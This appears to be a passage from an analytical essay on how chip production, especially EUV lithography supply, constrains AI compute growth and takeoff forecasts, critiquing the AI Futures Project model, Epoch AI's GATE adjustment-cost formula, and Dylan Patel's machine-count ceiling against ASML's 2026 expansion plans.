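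Even this slower growth would require chip production to expand quickly. If the leading developer's share of world compute stays constant and performance per unit of area improves 1.35-fold a year, doubling its compute in 2030 requires about 48% more chip area. That is close to the top of the range Davidson thought plausible. Between 2030 and 2035, the path multiplies the developer's compute by about 28, while Dean's rates for the years after 2027 would multiply the world's by about 14. To stay on the path, the developer would have to double its share of world compute, or chip production would have to grow faster than Dean expected.

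The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment as possible causes of a slowdown, without estimating how much each contributes. Others have put more weight on a single cause:

- Money. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year, and argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.
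- Construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. This would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.
- Lithography. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, has the yearly growth of AI compute falling from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines.

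Europe 2031 measures compute by data centres' electric power, so it leaves out gains in energy efficiency, which Dean put at 1.26-fold a year. Its total reaches about 370 gigawatts in 2031. The forecasters say their projected slowdown is in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. An earlier draft gives the Project's new figure as 300 gigawatts by 2030, and the forecasters put its 2025 estimate for the same year at 435 gigawatts. A shortage of chipmaking tools may therefore have lowered the Project's forecast path, but that path would still be fixed in advance.

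### How far compute growth moves the results

The AI Futures Project has published two comparisons that give some idea of how much the compute path matters. Both change compute growth and research workforce growth together, so compute alone must account for only part of the difference.

In the first comparison, the forecast date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, moves from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the delay. Treating experiment compute as a separate input and updating the parameter estimates each add another year. The remaining two years arise because, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before it can automate all coding.

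In the second comparison, the forecasters assumed that events would continue at 65% of AI 2027's pace. Takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if compute and staff grow more slowly. This slower growth delays the end of takeoff by about a year, but it also delays the start, so takeoff lasts only a few months longer.

Some other parameters matter far more. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. The December model uses the trend in time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The length of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves as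 effective compute grows.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, diminishing returns in software research and the rate at which better AI automates more tasks have the largest effects. Every simulation uses the same compute path, so the analysis can't show how a different path would change the results. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall", which he describes as including slower growth in compute and labour from about 2030.

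The slowdown has a modest effect partly because of its timing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 2028 as the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, for the arrival of an automated coder. Most of the slowdown comes after that. In simulations where AI takes longer, more of the progress has to happen while compute is growing slowly.

### A larger estimate of the delay

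Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found much longer delays. They assume that AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Ideas get harder to find, so algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. With training and experiment compute growing together, the result is a simple rule:

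Growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

The rule holds only if a given percentage increase in training compute has the same proportional effect at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seem to shrink somewhat at the largest scales.

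For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute shrink with scale, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

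OpenAI's compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. If the horizon keeps pace with compute, a developer whose compute only doubled each year would see its horizon double about once a year. If compute grew 1.25-fold a year, the horizon would take about three years to double.

These delays are longer than the AI Futures Project's mainly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms depend only on compute. Adding human researchers as an input changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they rule out AI labour that could keep software improving when compute is scarce, so their estimate depends on whether software can advance without more chips. The slowdown they study comes from a company's spending plans, but a shortage of chipmaking tools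 that cut compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect in their equation.

### Why a fixed path suits a short takeoff

If takeoff lasts only months, a fixed path for compute is a reasonable simplification, because nearly all the chips in use during that time will come from fabs that already exist or are almost finished. AI that appears when a new fab is half built can do little to change the number of tools delivered that year.

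The effect of an error in the assumed growth of chip production builds up slowly. Suppose that, starting from Dean's 2027 totals, chip production grows either 1.65-fold or 1.25-fold a year, chips improve 1.35-fold a year in both cases, and no chips drop out. The faster rate gives a compute stock only 16% larger after one year, but three times as large after five.

Over several years, AI could also begin to change the path of compute growth by improving chip factories or earning enough to pay for more of them. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and the growth of the wider economy. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, adjusts for this by hand, raising the probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because a year might be enough for these effects to matter. He raises the probability of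 a takeoff shorter than one year only from 26% to 30%.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a third modeller, Brendan Halstead, writes that including hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He therefore gives each simulation a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. It is hard to justify the two-year maximum by pointing to new tool factories, since even an ordinary fab takes longer than that to build and bring to full output. AI would have to greatly shorten construction or get much more from existing tools.

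Because the model ties compute growth to calendar dates, it also tends to produce slower takeoffs when AI arrives later. Compute grows more slowly in later years, so an automated coder that arrives late gets less help from new chips. Kokotajlo doubts this pattern. He points out that the world would have accumulated far more compute by then, and AI that crossed the threshold could use all of it at once.

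## Epoch AI's GATE: faster expansion costs more

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how much compute the world would choose to build if building it faster cost more per unit. The AI Futures Project's model instead takes the growth of computing power as an input. None of GATE's equations explicitly represents chipmaking tools. Its assumptions about how fast toolmakers can expand are all implicit in one cost formula, mainly in two of its parameters.

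### A planner who invests in compute

In GATE, a single imaginary "social planner" controls the whole world economy. Economists often use this device to avoid modelling markets, prices and competing firms. Each year from 2025, the planner divides world output, which starts at $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training AI systems and running them. It makes these choices to maximize a typical household's lifetime benefit from consumption, with future consumption discounted by 5% a year.

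More training compute allows AI to do more tasks. By default, AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start, and all of them once training has used 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Automation rises from its starting level to completion over about six orders of magnitude, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do, while people do the rest. Tasks depend on one another, so those that still need people limit total output. As output rises, the planner has more to invest, and the cycle repeats.

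In Davidson's model, heavy spending starts only at wake-up. GATE's planner has reason to invest long before AI earns anything because, by default, it knows from the first year that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute this will take. The adjustment cost determines how much compute the investment buys.

### The adjustment-cost formula

In its guide to the model, Epoch AI gives the cost of adding compute as:

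I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

The symbols have these meanings:

- I_Q is the amount the planner actually spends on computing hardware in a year.
- I_q is what the same hardware would cost if fast expansion carried no penalty.
- Q is the compute stock, in FLOP per year.
- H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that one dollar buys. The penalty-free price of a unit of compute is therefore 1/H.
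- χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply costs rise. The default is 4 and the range is 3 to 5.
- a is the adjustment timescale, which sets how soon costs start to rise. The default is 2 years and the range is 1 to 4.

The formula is easier to read in terms of x, the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, which equals I_q × H ÷ Q. Dividing both sides by I_q then gives the average cost of a unit of compute relative to its penalty-free price:

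Relative cost = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χax)

The last unit added in a year costs more than the average, at (1 + ax)^(χ−1) times the penalty-free price. With the default settings, the costs are as follows:

| Compute added in a year (x) | Average relative cost | Relative cost of the last unit | Total spending, as a multiple of the stock's penalty-free value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
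| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 78 |

These are gross additions, before subtracting the 30% of capacity lost each year. Replacing that loss alone costs more than twice the penalty-free price. Adding 100% gives net growth of 70%, which doubles the stock in about a year if growth is continuous.

The planner in GATE builds compute gradually only because faster expansion costs so much more. Suppose that no hardware wears out and chip quality stays the same. Quadrupling the stock in one year then costs 300 times the value of the original stock. Doubling it in each of two years costs 30 times that value, and spreading the same growth over four years costs about nine times.

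### Where the settings come from

The two-year timescale comes from data on how long fabs take to build. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, studied 635 new fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or just under 1.9 years. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, which Epoch AI gives as 1.6 to 2.2 years. Epoch AI concludes that under normal conditions the industry can expand fab capacity substantially in just under two years.

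VerWey's figures exclude permits and other preparation, and he estimates that the whole process typically takes two to four years. They also exclude extensions to existing fabs, a common way for firms such as TSMC and Samsung to add capacity. The figures are averages over a period in which construction times changed. In the United States, construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, compared with 642 days in Taiwan in the 2010s.

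The more serious problem for tool supply is that the sample consists of fabs built one by one in ordinary markets, when firms could usually get the tools they ordered. According to VerWey, the building accounts for only 20–40% of the cost of a new fab, and most of the rest goes on equipment. His data show how long one project takes, but not what would happen if chipmakers tried to start five times as many at once, all needing tools from the same few suppliers.

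Epoch AI also converts a length of time into a cost parameter, but only loosely. It describes 1/a as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. If a is two years, that rate is 50% a year, but compute then already costs 3.75 times its price without the penalty. The description fits better if costs rise only quadratically (χ = 2), because compute then costs 1.5 times that price.

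Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement alone. For ordinary capital it uses quadratic costs, an exponent of 2, as is common in economics. It argues that compute must be harder to expand because chips depend on lithography machines, advanced packaging and specialised chemicals, whose suppliers cannot grow quickly. It therefore chooses an exponent from 3 to 5 for compute. This reasoning supports an exponent above 2, but no data from the chip industry favour 4 over 3 or 5. The choice has a large effect on costs. Under GATE's defaults, if the stock of ordinary capital doubled in a year, the new capital would cost 1.5 times the normal price, compared with 10 times for compute.

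The 30% annual loss is based on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 18,688 graphics processors from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That lifetime implies an annual loss closer to 36%, but some of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

The example in Epoch AI's table of parameters is a poor guide to choosing a value for the timescale, a. It states that if a is one year and costs are quadratic, investing 100% of the stock's value in a year means losing around 70% of the money. With those settings, adding a fraction x to the stock takes spending of x + x²/2 times the stock's value. When spending equals the stock's value, x is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, so 73% of the money becomes new compute and 27% is lost. If the 100% refers to the compute added instead of the money spent, the loss is a third. The 70% is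 probably the share of the money that becomes new compute. The mistake doesn't affect the model's calculations, but it makes a timescale of one year look much more wasteful than it is. With GATE's defaults for compute, spending the stock's value in a year would add 37% to the stock, and 63% of the money would be lost.

### What the formula implies for tool supply

The formula has no upper limit on x, so spending more always speeds up expansion in GATE. The only absolute limit on compute comes from the heat that computers give off. That limit is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, ten orders of magnitude above the initial stock. By contrast, a fixed number of EUV machines would limit chip output no matter how much was spent.

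GATE also has no waiting time: the model runs in one-year steps, and the compute that the planner pays for arrives without further delay. In its later work on lead times, however, Epoch AI estimates that the equipment for upgrading a fab, mostly from ASML, takes 12–18 months to deliver, that the whole upgrade takes about two years, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. In a footnote, it acknowledges that GATE does "not very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks". A high price can represent some delays, since buyers often pay more to get things sooner, but if a lithography machine takes a year to assemble, paying more can't get one built in three months.

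A less obvious problem is that the cost depends on chip output relative to the compute stock, whereas the difficulty for toolmakers depends on how fast chip output is growing, since existing tools can repeat last year's production. Suppose the stock is 100 units and fabs deliver another 100 during the year. After losses of 30, the stock is 170. If the same fabs deliver 100 units again the next year, x is 0.59 and each unit costs about 4.6 times the penalty-free price, even though the fabs needed no new tools.

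The formula can also understate how hard a sudden expansion would be. If those fabs kept delivering 100 units a year, the stock would eventually settle at 333, where losses equal deliveries, and the relative cost would be 2.3. If the planner then doubled chip output to 200 in a single year, the relative cost would rise only to about 4.7. In practice, with output per tool unchanged, fabs would need twice as many tools. If toolmakers normally supplied enough to replace or add 10% of the installed base each year, they would have to deliver at least ten times their usual number, and a twofold rise in the cost per unit hardly reflects that increase.

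These distortions disappear if compute has been growing at a steady rate for years, because chip output and the compute stock then grow at the same rate. The formula describes steady growth better than it describes a sudden rush to build, the situation that matters most for takeoff.

GATE also doesn't distinguish between more chips and better chips. The formula counts new compute in FLOP, so a better chip design raises x just as an additional fab would. Suppose the planner is adding 50% to the compute stock each year, and chip designers then double the performance of every chip at no extra cost. With the same budget, the planner should get twice as much new compute from the same fabs, but in GATE the addition rises only from 50% to 68% of the stock. This penalty is reasonable when better chips need a new manufacturing process and new machines, but it makes little sense when a new design runs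 on the same production line. Davidson's model has the opposite fault, because the number of chips grows at the same rate whether or not the better chips need new tools.

### How GATE compares with Davidson's range and with recent growth

GATE's cost formula can be applied to the growth rates that Davidson considered. In GATE, hardware efficiency initially grows at 27.5% a year. In steady growth, x is the sum of that rate, the growth rate of chip production and the 30% that replaces losses. If chip production grows at Davidson's best guess of 22%, compute costs 6.9 times its penalty-free price. The multiple is 5.5 at 10%, the bottom of his range, and 9.6 at 40%. Even with no growth in chip production, the multiple would be 4.4 because chips would still be getting better.

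Moving from the bottom of Davidson's range to the top therefore raises the unit cost by about 75%. Total spending relative to the stock rises about 2.5-fold because the planner also buys more compute. That is a lot of money, but a modest obstacle for a planner who controls all of world output and expects AI to multiply it. GATE's planner can reach growth rates that Davidson thought would surprise him simply by spending more.

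Recent growth in AI chips gives a rough check on the formula. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as new AI compute has since 2024, x is about 1.2 and the average cost under the formula is around 14 times the penalty-free price.

Such a large penalty is hard to interpret because of GATE's starting price. Epoch AI bases this penalty-free price on the roughly $40,000 that buyers paid for an Nvidia H100 in 2023. But expansion was already very fast that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the price presumably included any premium for speed. Either GATE counts this premium twice, or rapid growth raised costs by much less than the formula suggests.

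However, the comparison is weaker evidence about the cost of expanding the whole chip industry, because much of the recent growth came from switching existing fab lines to AI chips, which is much cheaper than building new lines. Once no lines are left to switch, costs could rise as steeply as GATE assumes, or more steeply.

### Growth and investment results

Epoch AI published its first results alongside *GATE* in March 2025. In these results, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

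Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave more detail three months later in *AI and explosive growth redux*. With default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as above 30% a year, requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

That date also shows how much the missing delays matter. The simulation starts in 2025. By Epoch AI's own lead-time estimates, a new leading-edge fab started that year would open in 2029 or 2030, and an upgrade to an existing fab wouldn't be finished until 2027. Nearly all the compute behind growth in 2027 would therefore have to come from fabs and tools that already existed when the planner began to invest.

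The planner's first-year investment in AI is just as implausible, at about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho attribute this to the value of full automation. The world pays workers around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of that work, so bringing it forward even slightly can justify huge spending. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but grant that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI calls the figure dubious and argues that investors who are unsure of their returns would expand in stages.

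The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much compute such a sum would buy. GATE's default starting values are 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI and 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar for hardware efficiency. If the first figure is taken as the whole stock, replacing it would cost $10 billion without any penalty for speed. At that price, $25 trillion would buy 2,500 times the existing stock. With the adjustment cost, the same sum would add only about 5.4 times the existing stock, assuming it all goes to hardware. After losses, the stock would end the year at about six times its starting size. By the same calculation, $200 billion, roughly what the major AI firms spent in 2024, would about double the stock.

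So 125 times as much money adds a little over four times as much compute. A larger starting stock would change the figures, but not this pattern. If the stock started at 10^29 FLOP a year, which is the top of GATE's range, spending $25 trillion would multiply it by about 3.5. The adjustment cost greatly slows the growth of compute, even though it doesn't deter the planner from spending.

In this calculation, the penalty for fast expansion makes up more than 99% of the $25 trillion. GATE treats that money as output used up, as if it were spent on overtime, wasted materials and rushed construction. In a real shortage, much of it would be profit for companies such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Their owners could spend it or invest it elsewhere, and some would probably go into building more capacity. GATE has no prices or firms, so it cannot separate the real cost of fast expansion from a transfer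 to whoever owns the scarce tools.

Potlogea and Ho also tested three optional additions to the model that make its results less extreme:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and therefore invest less in it.
- Investors give a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI cannot move to others.

With all three additions switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two additions together lower first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. None of the three concerns how fast the world can make chips.

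### How much the adjustment cost matters

Epoch AI's published results include no run that varies χ or a. Its guide lists the parameters that matter most in its experience: the compute needed for full automation, the size of the gap before it, and the returns to hardware and software research. The list does not include adjustment costs. Epoch AI planned a fuller sensitivity analysis to show which parameters matter most.

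The formula itself is very sensitive to both settings. When the planner adds 100% to the stock in a year, changing χ alone from 3 to 5 raises the relative cost from 4.3 to 24. Changing a alone from one year to four raises it from 3.75 to 39. The table below shows the two settings in combination. Its last two columns assume that the planner spends ten times the stock's penalty-free value every year.

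| Settings | Relative cost of adding 100% in a year | Compute added each year | Time for the stock to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (χ = 3, a = 1) | 2.3 | 214% | 1.3 years |
| Default (χ = 4, a = 2) | 10 | 100% | 3.3 years |
| Hardest (χ = 5, a = 4) | 156 | 47% | 13 years |

The planner cannot avoid a large expansion of hardware by relying on better software. Full automation needs 10^36.5 effective FLOP of training. Running AI for longer on each task can replace at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of this, and by default software can improve by at most four orders of magnitude. That still leaves about 10^30 FLOP of actual computation, which would take the starting stock a hundred years. Finishing in one year would therefore take a stock about a hundred times as large. Growing the stock that much at the rates in the table would take about two and a half years with the easiest settings,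 six and a half with the defaults and 27 with the hardest.

In the full model, the planner can offset harsher settings by spending more, which may be why Epoch AI did not find adjustment costs especially important. With the harshest settings, spending 1,000 times the stock's value a year would make the stock grow tenfold in less than two years. This would initially cost about $10 trillion a year, which GATE's planner can afford. After the stock had grown a hundredfold, and with chips giving perhaps four times the performance per dollar, it would cost $250 trillion a year, more than twice world output in 2025. The planner would then have to accept slower expansion unless the economy had already grown enormously.

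The two parameters therefore probably have little effect on whether GATE's economy reaches full automation, but they could delay it by years. The effect would be largest in the later stages, when the stock is too big for the planner to multiply just by spending more. A full test would require solving the model again for each setting, because the planner would also change when it invests and how it splits money between chips and research.

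### What the reviewers said

 

The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, calls GATE "an impressive achievement" and particularly values how it distinguishes better software from better hardware. But he calls its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asks for a clearer explanation of why the formulas take the form they do, especially the one for the adjustment costs of capital. He adds that such modelling has to start somewhere, and that a definite formula at least gives people something to argue about.

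In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviews the GATE paper, on which he spent about three hours, skimming parts of it. He thinks GATE does better than earlier takeoff models at showing how AI earns money that people then invest in more fabs. His main objection is that he could not see how it handles the hardest questions about takeoff. One is whether AI could greatly change how fast people build fabs, either by automating the work or, once far beyond human ability, by finding a way around the existing chip supply chain. He calls the model's assumptions on such questions "fatal" because he thinks they amount to ignoring superhuman performance.

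The equations support his point about fabs. AI can increase the money available for chips and, through research spending, improve the chips. But χ and a stay fixed throughout a simulation, so expanding the stock by a given percentage carries the same penalty in 2025 as it does once AI can do every task. A user can choose lower values to represent easier chip production, but those values apply from the first year, long before AI could have made production easier.

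Epoch AI's later publications on GATE don't directly answer either reviewer's point about expansion. Potlogea and Ho come closest, noting that some critics think the model leaves out too many obstacles, such as the need for robots, while others think it makes AI progress too slow. They conclude that people should be less certain either way. That is a fair response to a dispute about economic growth in general, but the opposing errors need not cancel out for chipmaking tools. The missing delays make compute grow too fast early in a simulation, and the fixed penalty may make it grow too slowly later, once AI could help build fabs. GATE's developers say their adjustment cost may not fully capture some limits, including chip manufacturing capacity, which they leave for future versions to model separately.

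## Forecasts that count lithography machines

GATE's planner can always expand faster by paying more. Forecasters who count lithography machines instead argue that the number of EUV machines is nearly fixed for the next few years, and that it limits how many advanced chips the world can make, however much buyers offer for them. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel used such a count to estimate how many AI chips the world could make each year by 2030.

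Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that ASML's output of EUV machines would become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. Packaging, power and data centres have all held back AI compute, but companies can expand them fairly quickly. He expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027, and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion.

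### Where the 3.5 machines per gigawatt come from

Patel measures AI chips by the electric power of the data centres they fill. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, he says, takes about 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers. Around 20 of them need EUV, and each of those takes one pass through an EUV machine. The rest of the calculation is short:

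- The 3-nanometre wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes.
- The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Memory accounts for a large part of this. Even if every 5-nanometre wafer needed 20 passes, those wafers would use only 120,000 of the 2 million passes. That leaves almost 800,000 for memory, or nearly five per wafer. Memory makers are also using more EUV as they move to newer designs. Two more passes per memory wafer would raise the requirement from 3.4 machines per gigawatt to about 4.

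Patel believes chipmakers already have 250 to 300 lithography machines. Adding each year's deliveries brings the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make at most 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. The total stock of compute could be much larger, since it also includes chips made in earlier years.

Patel overestimates capacity in 2030 by counting machines delivered that year as if they worked all year. ASML takes each machine apart to ship it, then reassembles and tests it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. With only the machines delivered by the end of 2029, about 605 in his projection, the ceiling for 2030 is 173 gigawatts. He also leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, for simplicity, he says, and this lowers his estimate. At 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, a gigawatt would take only 2.5 machines, and 700 machines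 could supply about 275 gigawatts.

A gigawatt is also an awkward unit for a limit on computing power. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI processors improved about 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a gigawatt of 2030 chips would do 2.7 times as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of 2026 chips. The physical limit is on wafers, so if newer chips drew less power per wafer, the ceiling in gigawatts would fall even if each wafer gave as much computing power as before. At Patel's ratio, 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million 3-nanometre wafers, about six times the output that his interviewer suggested as a rough figure for that process (150,000 wafers a month).

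### How many of the machines serve AI

The 200 gigawatts would require every EUV machine to be used for making AI chips and their memory, which Patel says won't happen. Chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. If half of the machines were used for AI, the limit would be 100 gigawatts.

His figures also give a rough idea of AI's present share of the installed machines. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips would occupy about 70 machines, or a quarter of the total. The true share is probably higher, because other countries buy AI chips too. The 3.5 ratio is for Rubin, and may not fit the older chips that make up much of this year's supply.

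On these numbers, about 2.5x of the tenfold increase from 20 to 200 gigawatts a year comes from having more machines, and the remaining 4x comes from moving machines from other products to AI. Most of the increase therefore depends little on how fast ASML can build machines.

Patel also says in the interview that no more capacity can be shifted from phones and PCs to AI. That may be nearly true of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, where SemiAnalysis expects AI's share to reach 86% in 2027. If it were true of EUV machines in general, the ceiling in 2030 would be much closer to 50 gigawatts than to 200.

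The demand Patel describes adds up to about 256 gigawatts a year, more than even the higher figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel thinks a quarter of the ceiling is a reasonable share for OpenAI, but he expects Anthropic and Google each to need about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space.

Chipmakers could partly get around the limit by making AI chips without EUV. Older 7-nanometre processes can use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns and need several passes for fine ones. The interviewer suggested that using old 7-nanometre lines might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel accepted that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but he thought the chips would be much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly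 between chips than within one. When each chip has less computing power, more data has to travel over the slow links. EUV machines therefore limit the supply of good AI chips more than the supply of AI chips overall.

### ASML's plans since March 2026

ASML has since announced faster expansion than Patel expected, though from a slightly lower start. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard ("low-NA") EUV machines. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110. ASML would then pass Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. These numbers exclude "high-NA" machines, a newer type that prints finer detail and that Intel has begun to use in production.

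The plan reassured investors. Analysts had seen ASML as a key bottleneck, according to *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, Reuters, 2026). The plan also allowed for a new customer, Terafab, the chip factory that Musk is building in Texas. On the July investor call, finance chief Roger Dassen described 85 machines as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its suppliers (transcript in Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said ASML had the capacity to meet demand, but demand was still changing.

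ASML promised in April not to become the bottleneck, but three months later it no longer expected to keep up with demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports Fouquet's statement that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML was looking for ways to exceed the extra 30% in 2028, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030.

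The shortfall supports Patel's view that EUV machines will become a limit, and suggests this may happen a year earlier than he thought. It doesn't support his figure for how many machines ASML can make, because ASML was raising its plans at the same time.

### How ASML means to build more machines

Most of the planned increase comes from using existing factories better. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a machine used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's clean rooms, the dust-free halls where workers build and test it. ASML is trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less where it believes quality won't suffer. It is also converting the clean-room space used by research and development to production, and working with suppliers to remove their bottlenecks.

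If clean-room space is the limit, a shorter build time raises output because each bay is free sooner for the next machine. Cutting it from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 lets the same space produce 38–47% more machines a year. Two increases of 30% compound to 69%, so a further increase of 15–23% would have to come from elsewhere, such as the space taken from research. Dassen's 22 weeks was the build time a few quarters before July 2026, so this year's 65 machines may already include part of the gain.

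ASML can make these savings only once. Fouquet told investors that both increases would fit into existing buildings, but further growth will eventually need new buildings. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven on 8 September.

Suppliers are harder to speed up. Patel names four main parts of the machine: the light source, the optics, the moving stage that holds the wafer, and the moving stage that holds the mask (the stencil for the pattern). The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which he compares to craft work. Each machine has about 18 mirrors or lenses, so making 110 machines a year takes about 2,000 of them, compared with fewer than 1,200 for 65 machines. He guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work. A small example of the dependence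 on Zeiss came up on the July call. ASML was about to stop selling one model because it had nearly used up the optics made for it.

Higher prices have done little to ration the machines. By Patel's figures, 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Even if ASML tripled its prices and buyers had to recover the full cost of the machines from one year's chips, the data centre would cost only about 5% more. Yet Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than the improvement in its machines. Dassen said in July that strong demand gave ASML more freedom on prices, but that long lead times would delay the effect. Buyers could clearly afford to fund a faster expansion, including one at suppliers such as Zeiss, but they can't buy machines that ASML hasn't had time to build, whatever they pay.

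### More wafers from each machine

EUV capacity grows faster than the number of machines because newer models work faster. Deliveries planned for 2027 include 30% more machines than those in 2026, and Dassen told investors that they would provide about 45% more wafer capacity. Each machine would therefore be about 12% more productive on average.

ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. In a video accompanying its July results (ASML, 2026), Dassen said many of these upgrades are mainly software, so customers can raise output at once without stopping a machine for long. Sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. Upgrades add capacity faster than new machines do because they need neither a clean-room bay at ASML nor a new fab.

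A bigger improvement may come from a brighter light source, which exposes each part of the wafer in less time. ASML plans a 1,000-watt source, about twice the power that Patel gives for current machines, and expects it to increase the number of chips per machine about 50% by 2030.

The table recalculates Patel's ceiling with these changes. Each row starts with 275 machines at the end of 2025, the middle of his range, and uses his figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt at today's speed.

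| Path of yearly output | Machines at the end of 2030 | Ceiling if all serve AI (gigawatts a year) | Ceiling if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: 70 in 2026, rising to 100 in 2030 | 705 | 200 | 100 |
| The same, with every machine 50% faster | 705 | 300 | 150 |
| ASML's July plans, then 110 a year | 755 | 215 | 110 |
| The same, with only the 2030 deliveries 50% faster | 755 | 230 | 115 |
| The same, with every machine 50% faster | 755 | 325 | 160 |
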